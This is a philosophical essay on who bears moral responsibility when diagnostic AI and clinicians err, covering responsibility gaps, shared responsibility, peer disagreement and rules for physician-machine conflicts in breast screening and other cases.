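Suppose the screening programme replaces its second radiologist with a machine, in this case software trained on thousands of labelled mammograms, and treats its verdicts exactly as it treated the colleague's. The radiologist and the machine both miss a small tumour in one woman's mammogram, and she receives an all-clear. The machine's miss contributed as much to that result as a colleague's would have. Whether the machine is also morally responsible for it depends on what moral responsibility requires.

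### Which conditions present machines meet

The machine is a cause, and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives its miss the same degree of causal responsibility as the radiologist's. But being a cause isn't enough for blame, since the faulty gasket was a cause too. Most accounts of moral responsibility also require some control over what happened and some knowledge of the possible consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, adds the social ability to understand criticism of one's conduct and respond by defending or changing that conduct.

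Software that only reads images does badly on these tests. It has control in a limited sense, because its verdict depends on the image, but it has no information about what a missed cancer does to a person, and nobody can discuss the verdict with it. A language model, which produces text, comes closer. Nyholm wrote in 2017 that an automated car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions, but a present-day language model can give reasons for a recommendation and withdraw it when someone points out a mistake. It can also describe the harm a missed cancer does.

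Philosophers disagree about how much that matters. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides them into two camps. The accommodating camp holds that a machine could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and judgements about norms. The sceptical camp holds that moral agency also requires something present systems lack, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act *for* reasons and not just in line with them.

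In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that responsibility requires commitments that an agent owns, whereas a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs using patterns learned from data. He holds that any meaning in those outputs comes from people. A model usually picks its words partly at random, but Keshet denies that this amounts to choice.

The appeal to mechanism does not settle the question, because a complete description of a brain's cells would not include commitments either. The point about ownership is more persuasive. A radiologist who clears an image can be held to that judgement. They may have to explain it a year later, apologise to the patient, and read more carefully from then on. A language model can write the explanation and the apology, but its developers largely determine whether it does better with the next patient.

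Other sceptics set conditions that are harder to test. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) restrict moral agency to humans because AI systems lack autonomy and sentience, and *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* adopts the physician Edmund Pellegrino's requirement that a moral agent act consciously. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so these accounts cannot settle the question for every future system. But the machine in the screening programme fails even the functional test, because it cannot give or respond to reasons.

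### The argument for a responsibility gap

People can usually tell whom to hold responsible for damage done by an ordinary machine or tool. If someone burns down a house while using a candle normally, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains this by who controls the device. Operating instructions tell users how a device will behave, and so pass control from the manufacturer to them. Sometimes nobody has enough control. For example, a technician on Earth may steer a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. In that case nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

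Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from experience which kinds of terrain are easy to cross. It too drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmers can say that their method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. The error need not be a defect, either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The argument has five steps:

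1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can sufficiently control and predict it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently control and predict some of what learning machines do.
3. So no person is responsible for those things.
4. The machine is not responsible for them either.
5. So nobody is responsible for them.

The first three steps follow a reconstruction in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023). To show that there is a responsibility gap, the argument also needs the claim that somebody ought to be responsible. Without that claim, any harm for which nobody is responsible, such as damage from a storm at sea, would count as a gap.

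Medical software raises a slightly different problem from the Mars vehicle, because it doesn't have to keep learning once it is in use. Lang and colleagues describe a network that Google trained on 91,000 mammograms with known diagnoses and then tested on new ones. Testing showed how often the network was wrong, but not why it labelled a particular image as it did. Its makers could therefore predict its error rate but not which tumours it would miss, and much the same is true of a person reading mammograms.

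In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this because his medical example, a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, is meant for places that have no senior pathologist. He adds that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. This is wrong for double reading, where a machine that finds tumours the radiologist overlooks is useful even though an expert reads every image. A four-eyes rule that pairs a person with a machine always includes someone who can be held responsible, but it is difficult to say what that person is responsible for.

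### Whether the gap exists

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways of denying that there is a responsibility gap. One is to deny that anybody did wrong. On this view, if software diagnoses 97.5 per cent of cases correctly and that meets the accepted standard, the remaining errors are like the few defective items that a factory's customers agree to accept. They reply that this assumes that meeting the standard of care is enough to make a practice morally acceptable.

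The other way is to trace the harm back to a person. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a task to a machine keep their responsibility for it. In his view, clinicians who let software run a lottery for scarce treatment are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. Nyholm supports this by arguing, against Matthias's first premise, that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random can be responsible for the harm it does, even though they could neither predict nor control it.

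Nyholm's example refutes the premise as stated. People can be responsible for an accident if they foresee the kind of harm a machine may do and are free not to take the risk, even if they don't foresee the particular accident. But it doesn't follow that somebody is responsible for every accident. A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash can be traced back to the drinking because drinking before driving was already a fault. If a hospital introduces a carefully tested machine to find cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed, there may be no earlier fault to trace the harm to.

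Lang and colleagues test these replies with the case of a *deferential radiologist*, who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A diagnostic system that is more accurate than he is, and that has been right before when they disagreed, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. It is hard to say that he should have insisted, because he had good evidence that insisting would usually be a mistake.

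One way to decide whether such a case leaves a gap is to ask whether a person who made the same mistake would have been to blame. If the signs were so faint that careful physicians would have missed them, nobody would be to blame for a human error either, so using a machine has not removed any blame. But Google's network, which did better than American radiologists on average, missed one cancer that all six radiologists in a comparison found. A person who overlooked that tumour would have had to explain the miss, and might well have been careless. The network was not careless, and the people who built and used such a machine may not have been either.

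The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggests. It covers errors that would have been somebody's fault if a person had made them, and that happened although everyone involved took proper care. A sceptic could call these errors accidents, which is reasonable when the issue is compensation, since insurance can pay for accidents. Nyholm describes a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that everyone who uses an automated car should pay into an insurance scheme, because they all impose the same risk. But insurance does not satisfy people who want to see somebody punished. John Danaher uses the term *retribution gap* for cases where people look for a culprit but no one deserves punishment.

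### Taking responsibility for a machine's mistake

In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google wrote in its report that it "clearly" bore some responsibility. Three months later, a man died when his Tesla struck a lorry while in autopilot mode. Tesla expressed sympathy but said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Google may simply have been admitting fault, but according to the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, people can also make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, much as they take on an obligation by promising.

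Lang and colleagues use this idea to fill the gaps in responsibility that opaque medical software leaves. Under their proposal, which they call *shared responsibilization*, clinicians, hospitals and developers should voluntarily take responsibility for errors that are not strictly their fault, and no single person should have to take all of it.

| Gap | What the opaque software makes difficult | Who should take it on |
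|---|---|---|
| **Anticipatory** | Foreseeing when and for whom it will fail | Developers and their companies |
| **Corrective** | Preventing the same error from happening again | Developers and their companies |
| **Explanatory** | Telling a patient how it reached its result | Clinicians and hospitals |
| **Retrospective accountability** | Answering for harm it has already done | Clinicians and hospitals |

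The deferential radiologist would apologise for giving the patient a false sense of security. The hospital might help with the family's losses, and the developers would use the error to improve the software. An apology might invite a lawsuit, but Lang and colleagues expect accurate software to mean fewer errors that anyone could sue over.

This division gives each duty to the people best placed to carry it out. It also avoids the pie fallacy, because people can divide tasks even if they cannot divide blame. It is harder to explain why blameless people should accept these duties. Lang and colleagues appeal to what Shlomo Cohen calls *forced supererogation*. A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, and people may normally decline it without doing wrong. In a forced case, the only alternative to the act is wrong, though not blameworthy.

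Lang and colleagues say that refusing responsibility is wrong because everyone involved knew they were adopting a tool whose errors nobody could explain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they must volunteer for responsibility. If adopting the tool made them responsible for its errors, they are responsible whatever they say afterwards. A simpler explanation is that people who impose a risk, even a justified one, owe something to those it harms. If a careful driver hits a child who has run into the road, the driver is not to blame, but would be wrong to drive on and owes the family more than a passer-by does.

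A declaration can create a duty to apologise or pay, but it cannot make a careful radiologist careless, so it does not make anyone deserve blame. It also cannot make the software explainable. A hospital that accepts the duty to explain can honestly tell the woman that it used a machine and how often the machine errs, but it may have to add that nobody knows why the machine missed her tumour.

### What a correct decision may lack

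In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka considers decisions by people who have special duties to those affected, such as judges and doctors. She argues that a person facing life imprisonment, or the refusal of life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what it means for that particular life. If a machine decides, nobody bears this moral weight, and the person does not receive what philosophers call *recognition respect*. Susienka thinks this would be true even if the machine made no error and human experts agreed with its decision. The people who hand over such decisions also lose something by giving up part of their responsibility for one another.

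This objection does not depend on Matthias's premises, and better software would not answer it. It is less clear how far the objection applies to breast screening. The woman never meets the radiologists who read her image, and a radiologist who passes a hundred normal images in a session can hardly reflect on each woman's life. Susienka's argument has more force when a doctor tells a patient that she has cancer and discusses treatment with her. A programme could let a machine read images and still leave that conversation to a person. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to decide which.

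### Responsibility spread over a network

Luciano Floridi's *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2013) starts from the harm rather than the wrongdoer. His model comes from logic, where a group can have *distributed* knowledge. If one doctor knows that a patient has one of two diseases, and another knows that it is not the first, together they have enough information to name the disease, though neither does alone. Floridi looks for a similar pattern in ethics, where people, programs and organisations can each do something that is neither good nor bad and together cause serious harm.

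In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) proposes that every agent who helped to cause such a harm should by default be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. Those who can show they were not involved are excused. He takes the idea partly from strict liability in law, which does not require proof of fault, and partly from *back propagation*, a method of training neural networks that works backwards from an error in the output and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. Laws, incentives and social pressure make the corresponding adjustments in a society.

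Two Dutch court cases show when the default applies and when it doesn't. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, the Supreme Court held all three members of such a group fully responsible, because each could easily have put things right. The law also let three boats moor next to one another on a river. When a fourth joined them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the others. All four boats were necessary for the offence, so the court assigned responsibility according to who could easily have corrected it.

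Floridi's proposal gives each reader full responsibility for a missed cancer, so adding a reader does not reduce anyone's share. It may also give the machine full responsibility. He requires only that agents regulate their own behaviour to some extent, interact with their surroundings and learn, and he thinks some artificial agents do all this. But in his scheme, holding an agent responsible mainly means changing its behaviour so that the system does better next time. Developers can do that to a machine by retraining it, but the machine still cannot tell the woman why it passed her image, and nobody has grounds to resent it.

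Floridi accepts that his scheme may seem unfair to people who did nothing wrong. He replies that the aim is prevention, and that everyone would know the rule in advance. Advance notice helps only people who can act on it. A radiologist who has no say over which software the hospital buys is more like the crew of one of the first three boats than a cyclist. Floridi also concedes that cautious members of a network may end up doing most of the work of preventing harm while reckless members rely on them.

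### Whether people and machines cooperate

Nyholm doubts that machines act independently enough to create many responsibility gaps. He distinguishes several grades of agency. The simplest is that of a robot, imagined by Philip Pettit, that moves around a room putting objects of a certain shape into a bucket. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some do so under a supervisor who can stop them. Nyholm thinks an automated car reaches this level but is not a responsible agent. He compares it to a small child who rakes leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. Parent and child are working together, even if the child does most of the raking. If an adult gets a child to rob a bank under the same kind of supervision, the adult is responsible for the robbery.

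To find the responsible people, then, one should ask who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can observe what it does, and who understands roughly how it works. In the screening programme, the radiologist may see the machine's verdicts, the hospital can stop using it, and only the manufacturer can change it. Nyholm admits that it can be hard to say which person is most responsible, and that a real gap could arise if people lost control of an advanced machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a related worry that if AI agents have no human operator, responsibility for what they do may become too diffuse to matter.

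The comparison with a child is weaker than it looks, because the child in the bank may well intend that the two of them rob it together, as Bratman's definition of a shared intention requires, while a car can take its passenger home without intending that they make the journey together. Nyholm's critics therefore suggest that people use such machines as police officers use dogs. A handler is responsible for sending a poorly trained dog into a crowd, and a breeder for selling a dangerous dog without a warning. The comparison with dogs explains why the humans in Nyholm's examples are responsible without assuming that the machine is anyone's partner.

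Researchers nevertheless speak of "human-AI teams". *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examines 53 papers that report experiments on such teams. The usual definitions require a common goal, but Hughes and Habli point out that these definitions leave unclear what it means to share a goal with an AI. The experiments covered five quite different kinds of team, so findings about one may not apply to another.

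Kempt and Nagel leave open whether a machine has goals at all. It has them in the sense that Pettit's robot has the goal of filling its bucket. But the goal of double reading is a sound result for the woman, and the developers trained the machine only to match the labels on old images. The machine does not care about the common goal. A radiologist who is just as indifferent to the woman still counts as a partner, because accepting the job means accepting its purpose. A machine cannot accept a job in this sense, since, as Porter and colleagues argue, it has tasks but no duties, and so it owes no one an effort to reach the goal.

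If so, the radiologist and the machine do not cooperate, even though the programme combines their verdicts. The radiologist still cooperates with other people, including those who chose, tested and installed the machine. In Kutz's terms, the radiologist intends to play a part in what the programme does, and that is enough to connect the radiologist to the joint result.

### Whether the human inherits the machine's share

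Lang and colleagues find it strange that working with a partner should be a reason for one party to carry the full blame for a missed cancer. The reasoning for blaming the radiologist alone is natural, and they describe it as a process of elimination: two readers share the responsibility, a machine cannot bear any, and so the radiologist must bear it all.

The reasoning also commits the pie fallacy, because it rests on the assumption that somebody must bear whatever responsibility the machine does not. In Kaiserman's case of the hardy victim, the first gunman's share stayed the same when a gun that went off by itself replaced the second assassin. Similarly, if a machine replaces the second radiologist and nothing else changes, the first radiologist's share should stay the same. Kaiserman, Chockler and Halpern, and Ludwig disagree about the size of that share, but none of their accounts makes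 it depend on whether the other reader is a person.

The same reasoning counts against Lang and colleagues' suggestion that collaboration is itself a reason not to give the human full blame. A radiologist who barely looked at the image is no less careless because a machine also missed the tumour. A radiologist who deferred to the machine has a better excuse, because its confident report changed what he had reason to believe. He is less to blame for that reason, not because the machine shares the blame.

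A machine might still increase the radiologist's share indirectly. On Kaiserman's account, a radiologist's share under the either-reader rule rises if the other reader's miss counts as a background condition rather than a cause. The radiologist would not be inheriting responsibility from the machine, since the same could happen with a human colleague. But people may more readily treat a machine's known error rate as part of the background, like the limited sharpness of the image.

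### Whether the human's duties grow

When a machine replaces a human second reader, the radiologist's duties can grow even if their share of responsibility for a given miss does not. A human colleague should say so if they are too tired to read or if an image is of a kind they rarely see, and they can warn the manager that the second reading has become a formality. A machine has no such duties, so somebody else must find out whether it works with the hospital's scanners and patients, keep a record of its errors, and withdraw it if it gets worse.

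Some of this work falls to the person who uses the machine. Verdicchio and Perin analyse human responsibility for medical AI in terms of meaningful control and *due diligence*, the care that someone in a given position ought to take. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* holds that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a tool incapable of ethical judgement. Military writers take a similar view of weapons. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, cites an argument that responsible commanders must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons they use.

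Extra duties make a person more blameworthy only if the person fails to meet them. Suppose a manufacturer warns that its software often misses tumours in dense breast tissue. Two radiologists examine such an image with equal care and both overlook the tumour. One has read the warning and arranged an additional scan, while the other has never opened the manual. Both made the same mistake in reading the image, but the second also failed to learn the software's limits. That failure is a separate fault, and would be one even if the radiologist had read the image perfectly.

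The person must also be able to carry out these duties. Devitt holds that people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and made the decision themselves. Ignorance does not excuse those who kept themselves uninformed. She fears that armed forces will put operators in positions where they can do little except follow the machine, and that the public will blame the operators when civilians die. A hospital could put its radiologists in a similar position by expecting them to check the machine's results but allowing only ten seconds for each. The failure to check properly would then be mainly the hospital's, because only the hospital can give them more time.

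## What agreement and disagreement between two judges require

Even a radiologist with plenty of time has to decide how to respond to another reader's verdict. If only one of them flags an image, one of them is wrong, and neither may be able to tell which. They may also both be wrong when they agree. Kempt and Nagel draw on the philosophical debate about how two people should respond to disagreement to explain why a machine cannot simply take a second physician's place.

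### Two experts who disagree

Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it, and a disagreement between them is a *peer disagreement*. David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the total equally. Two of them, who have always been equally good at such sums, work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and they are equally confident. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely.

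This is the *equal weight view*. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends it as the view that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement divides it into three claims:

- Learning that a peer disagrees gives someone a reason to think they have made a mistake.
- That reason is as strong as the reason their own opinion gives them to think they are right.
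- Any grounds for discounting the peer's opinion must be independent of the disagreement. It would count that the friend had drunk too much wine, but not that she got $45.

Without the last claim, people could come to think themselves better than their peers just by treating every disagreement as the other person's mistake, which Elga considers absurd.

Giving two judgments equal weight means compromising on how confident to be in each answer, not averaging the answers. Neither friend should conclude that the share is $44, because neither calculation supports that figure. If one physician is 70 per cent confident that a patient has a disease and an equally good colleague is 30 per cent confident, both should move to 50 per cent.

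Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that the equal weight view seems right in some cases. If two people with equally good eyesight watch a very close horse race and see different winners, neither should stay confident. But he rejects the view as a general rule. In 2005 he proposed a rival view, that how far each person should change their opinion depends on whose opinion fits the original evidence better. Suppose one physician has weighed a patient's test results correctly and thinks cancer unlikely, while her colleague thinks it likely because he has forgotten that a common drug can raise one of the readings. Under the equal weight view, both should change their opinions by the same amount, but under the rival view she may keep hers because her reasoning was sound.

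Her difficulty is that people who have reasoned badly often feel as sure as people who have reasoned well. The rival view is therefore more useful for judging the two physicians afterwards than for guiding them while they disagree. Peter van Inwagen also defends holding firm, on the ground that people may have insights they cannot convey to others, such as a physician's trained sense that something is wrong. Richard Feldman replies that the other person has private evidence too. He imagines two people looking out of a window. One sees the dean standing in the courtyard and the other sees nobody. Neither can share the other's experience, but both should become less confident.

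Kelly also argues that the evidence can leave room for more than one reasonable opinion. If one person is 70 per cent confident and another slightly less so, and each thinks the other's opinion reasonable, it seems odd to insist that both change their minds. According to *more hope for conciliationism* (2025), views that tell people to become much less confident in response to disagreement have received largely negative attention since philosophers first proposed them.

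Two physicians can avoid much of this dispute by asking each other why they disagree, rather than responding only to the fact that they do. The physician who forgot about the drug may realize his mistake within a minute, and once he admits it, they no longer disagree.

### What an independent agreement adds

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with a suspicious symptom have cancer. Each of two physicians flags 80 per cent of the patients with cancer (80 patients) and 10 per cent of those without it (90 patients). If only one physician examines the patients, a flagged patient has a 47 per cent chance of having cancer. If both examine them independently, they both flag 64 patients with cancer and 9 without, so a patient flagged by both has an 88 per cent chance of having it.

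If they disagree, the chance of cancer is only 16 per cent. It is well below half, even though both physicians are given equal weight, because most of these patients were healthy to begin with. But 16 per cent may be enough reason to order another test, since missing a cancer is usually much worse than testing someone needlessly. The physicians can therefore agree on what to do next before they know whose diagnosis is right.

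These figures change if the physicians tend to make the same mistakes. The table gives the chance of cancer when their verdicts are independent and when their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3 within each group of patients, those with cancer and those without.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both flag the patient** | 88% | 67% |
| **Only one does** | 16% | 16% |
| **Neither does** | 0.5% | 1.2% |

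Correlation makes agreement less informative. It does not change the meaning of a disagreement, because it reduces disagreements by the same proportion among the sick and the healthy, at least when the physicians are equally accurate, as they are here.

### Why a conflict with a machine is different

Kempt and Nagel apply the equal weight view to physicians, whom they regard as experts of equal standing. Their argument against replacing the second physician with a machine has five steps:

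1. If a peer disagrees, the physician in charge must justify the final diagnosis, whether or not the peer is right.
2. Two physicians can meet this burden by exchanging reasons, until one convinces the other or both see that they need more evidence.
3. A machine does not give such reasons, and it does not change its verdict in response to them.
4. So a physician can take one side in a conflict with a machine, but cannot resolve the conflict.
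5. A physician who has only taken a side cannot give the justification that responsibility for the diagnosis requires.

Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives an example of this burden. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and explaining why there will be no biopsy. If the tool is right, the patient suffers from the delay and the clinician may be liable for it.

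The claim that machines do not give reasons needs explaining, because engineers can often find out a good deal about how software reached a result. Kempt and Nagel point out that physicians explain a diagnosis by citing evidence and medical theory, not by describing what happened in their brains. They think describing a machine's training data and internal connections would be just as unhelpful. Methods such as LIME can list the features of a case that most influenced an output. Kempt and Nagel accept that such a list comes close to a set of reasons, but they argue that the physician still has to interpret it. If the software highlights the edge of a lump, the physician has to supply the idea that an irregular edge suggests cancer.

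The physician also cannot change the machine's result by giving it reasons. If the physician adjusted its settings until the result seemed sensible, the result would only repeat the physician's own opinion, which the machine was meant to check.

Braun and colleagues, whom Kempt and Nagel discuss, deny that a conflicting output creates a new burden, because physicians always have to weigh uncertain evidence and the output is simply more of it. Kempt and Nagel reply that one could say the same of a human second opinion, which physicians nevertheless treat as the judgement of an equal. This reply is hard to reconcile with their own conclusion that a machine is not a peer. But they don't need the reply, because the machine's reliability alone can create the burden. A physician must also have a reason for ignoring a reliable blood test, which is not a peer either.

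Reliability also raises the hardest problem for their argument. Physicians prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs help. A hospital could accept a machine's diagnoses on the same basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alvin Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson recognise an expert: the expert's arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past record. A machine that gives no arguments might still do well on the other four.

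Kempt and Nagel answer that a track record is a general fact and does not settle a dispute about a particular patient. But if a machine has been right in nine out of ten conflicts with the same physician, this is a strong reason to expect it to be right in the next one. Although this record is a reason to trust the machine's diagnosis, it does not explain what is wrong with the patient. The physician could use it to tell the patient why the hospital relies on the machine, but not what in her scan suggests cancer or what finding would show that the machine had made a mistake.

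### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel want to keep the speed and accuracy of autonomous diagnostic systems without giving them a peer's role. Under their *rule of disagreement*, a physician whose initial diagnosis conflicts with the system's must seek a second opinion from another physician. If the system confirms the diagnosis with enough confidence, the physician may go ahead. The rule covers only systems that reach their own diagnosis, not those that merely supply information. It also assumes that physicians are available. Where there are none, Kempt and Nagel think the need for medical care outweighs their worries about responsibility.

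Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that the first physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

The analogy is persuasive because nobody knows the colleague's reasons, not because the colleague cannot bear responsibility. If the colleague had left detailed notes, the first physician could study them, find them convincing and change the diagnosis, even though the colleague would still be unable to bear responsibility. The case also supports taking some further step more clearly than it supports asking another physician, since a new scan might settle the matter just as well.

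Kempt and Nagel's shorter essay, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, describes the additional physician as breaking a tie. But a physician who only adds a vote decides which diagnosis prevails without resolving the conflict, and Kempt and Nagel object to the same thing when a physician gives in to a machine. Their rule does what their argument requires only if the two physicians discuss the case. They also foresee that some physicians will look at the machine's diagnosis first and then work backwards to one that matches. Software could prevent this by responding only after the physician has entered a diagnosis.

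A conflict between a physician and a diagnostic machine doesn't always require a second physician. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel 2022) distinguishes three causes of conflict, using three imagined breast cancer patients. In the first case, the physician has copied the patient's earlier treatment wrongly from her file. In the second, the machine malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman who has no complaints. In the third, the physician sees no cancer and the machine reports an early stage of it, but the physician can understand how it might have reached that result. Kempt and colleagues call only the third case a *meaningful disagreement*. The distinction implies that a hospital should look for simple errors before it calls in another expert. But it doesn't help the physician identify the kind of conflict at the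 outset, since all three begin with the same unexpected message on a screen.

Kempt and colleagues also give physicians more freedom than the rule of disagreement does. A physician who has reasons for rejecting the machine's diagnosis may break the tie alone, and has what they call a "prerogative to be wrong". They worry that without this prerogative, physicians will avoid proposing rare diseases because they could be blamed if the machine turns out to be right.

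### Whether agreement needs justifying too

The rule saves time only because it lets physicians act on a machine's agreement without asking anyone else. Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement also needs a justification. A physician who seeks a second opinion should be able to say why they were unsure, why they chose that colleague and what they learned, whatever the colleague concludes. People can also reach the same conclusion by coincidence or for incompatible reasons. Two physicians may both recommend a biopsy, one because of the shape of a lump and the other because of specks of calcium nearby. If each thinks the other's sign is harmless, they disagree about what both signs mean and will discover this only by talking.

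Nobody can have that conversation with an opaque machine. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if a physician who disagrees with a machine needs a second physician, so does one who agrees with it. The hospital would then need a second physician for every patient, and the machine would slow diagnosis instead of speeding it up. They consider this a possible reason to reject the rule. They would rather make machines easier to interpret and train physicians to notice when a machine's accuracy declines.

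Agreement and disagreement do not necessarily need equal attention, although Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement is fallible. Suppose a machine replaces one of the two physicians in the earlier example and is equally accurate. If their errors are independent, the physician and the machine disagree about 194 of the 1,000 patients, and the physician is wrong about half of these. They agree about the other 806 and are wrong about only 13 of them. A hospital with few physicians therefore has good reason to assign them to the cases of disagreement.

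The objection becomes much stronger if the machine tends to make the same mistakes as the physician. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they disagree about only 136 patients but are wrong together about 42. The rule now seems more efficient because a second physician is needed less often, but more than three times as many errors go undetected. A hospital that counted only disagreements would therefore prefer the worse machine. To prevent this, a second physician could examine a random sample of the cases where the two agree, which would take far less time than examining them all.

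In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss cases in which a clinician and an AI make the same mistake. They call this *false confirmation*, a term they take from Rosenbacke and colleagues. The AI's agreement makes the clinician more confident in the wrong judgement, and the clinician may stop looking for the mistake.

Agreement may still affect how much blame the physician deserves. Kempt and colleagues compare two physicians who make the same misdiagnosis, and suggest that the one who consulted a machine deserves less blame. That is plausible if the physician reached a diagnosis and then had the machine check it, because the check was a sensible precaution. But a physician who changed the diagnosis to match the machine's without thinking it through took no such precaution.

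### Whether physicians really exchange reasons

The contrast between human colleagues and machines assumes that physicians who seek second opinions discuss their reasons. They probably don't always do so. Some screening programmes combine two radiologists' verdicts without any discussion. A colleague who glances at a scan in a corridor may say only that it looks harmless. If hospitals accept these opinions, they can't reject a machine's opinion just because it came without reasons.

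A weaker version of the contrast still holds. Even if nobody asks the colleague for reasons at the time, somebody can ask later, and the colleague will have to answer. Knowing this may also make the colleague more careful. But being able to ask later does not help a physician who must decide today and cannot reach the colleague until Monday.

Clinicians disagree about what sort of adviser an AI tool is. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025) reports interviews with people who diagnose or photograph suspicious moles. Some highly experienced clinicians turned to an AI tool in the few cases where they remained unsure, much as they would to a colleague. Some thought of it as a more expert colleague, others as a peer or a less expert one. The equal weight view applies only to peers. Someone who considers the tool an expert should change their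 mind more readily than someone who considers it a novice, even if both receive the same output.

### A clot in the lung

Many medical conflicts are about treatment, and the two sides may agree on the diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues give an invented example. A 75-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in a minor branch of a lung artery. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing. But this patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, and the drug could cause another bleed. The evidence on whether such small clots need treatment is mixed. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient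 closely.

Pozzi and colleagues consider three ways to settle the matter:

- **Defer to the machine.** PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar ones. But Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with anticoagulants. PE-TER may have neither piece of information.
- **Overrule the machine.** This keeps the decision with a person but may waste whatever the machine detected. Guidelines often say that people must be able to overrule an AI system without saying when they should. Pozzi and colleagues recall a 2015 roller-coaster accident at the Alton Towers theme park, where a member of staff overruled a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries.
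- **Ask a second physician.** The patient may need treatment before anyone else can study the case. The second physician might also recommend yet another treatment, leaving Dr Parker with three opinions instead of two.

Pozzi and colleagues would rather find out what the disagreement is about. The two sides may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or differ over values. PE-TER's and Dr Parker's recommendations could both be cautious, the machine's guarding against a larger clot and hers against a bleed. On reflection, she might choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than a full dose. She would also have to tell the patient about the clot. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one standard protocol for all disagreements, because the causes vary too much.

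Their advice to look for the cause is sensible, but the compromise needs more defence. The friends in the restaurant should not settle on $44 just because it lies between their answers, and a middle course of treatment can likewise be worse than either alternative. A short course would be right for this patient only if it suited her condition and wishes, and it would then be right even without the disagreement. The disagreement is still useful because it makes Dr Parker consider a short course.

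The case is also not a direct counterexample to Kempt and Nagel's rule, which concerns conflicting diagnoses, because Dr Parker and PE-TER agree that the patient has a clot. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a conflict that does fall under the rule. A physician suspects that a 68-year-old has a stomach or bowel complaint and recommends outpatient follow-up, while an AI system warns of a serious heart condition and advises immediate admission. If a bed is free, the physician could admit the patient and then consult a colleague, since an unnecessary night in hospital does less harm than an untreated heart condition. For urgent conflicts, a hospital could make it the default to take the safer step first and settle the diagnosis afterwards. That default would not help Dr Parker, because neither of her options is clearly safer, but it could still be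 useful in other cases.

### Machines that give reasons

Kempt and Nagel had in mind software that finds patterns in data but cannot discuss them. A language model can defend or withdraw a diagnosis, which seems to refute the claim that machines neither give reasons nor respond to them.

To some extent it does. If a model reports specks of calcium in one corner of a mammogram and adds that they can be an early sign of cancer, the physician can look for them. How the model produced the sentence doesn't affect whether the specks are there or what they mean. The explanation also states the medical meaning, which the physician would have to supply if the model only highlighted a patch of the image.

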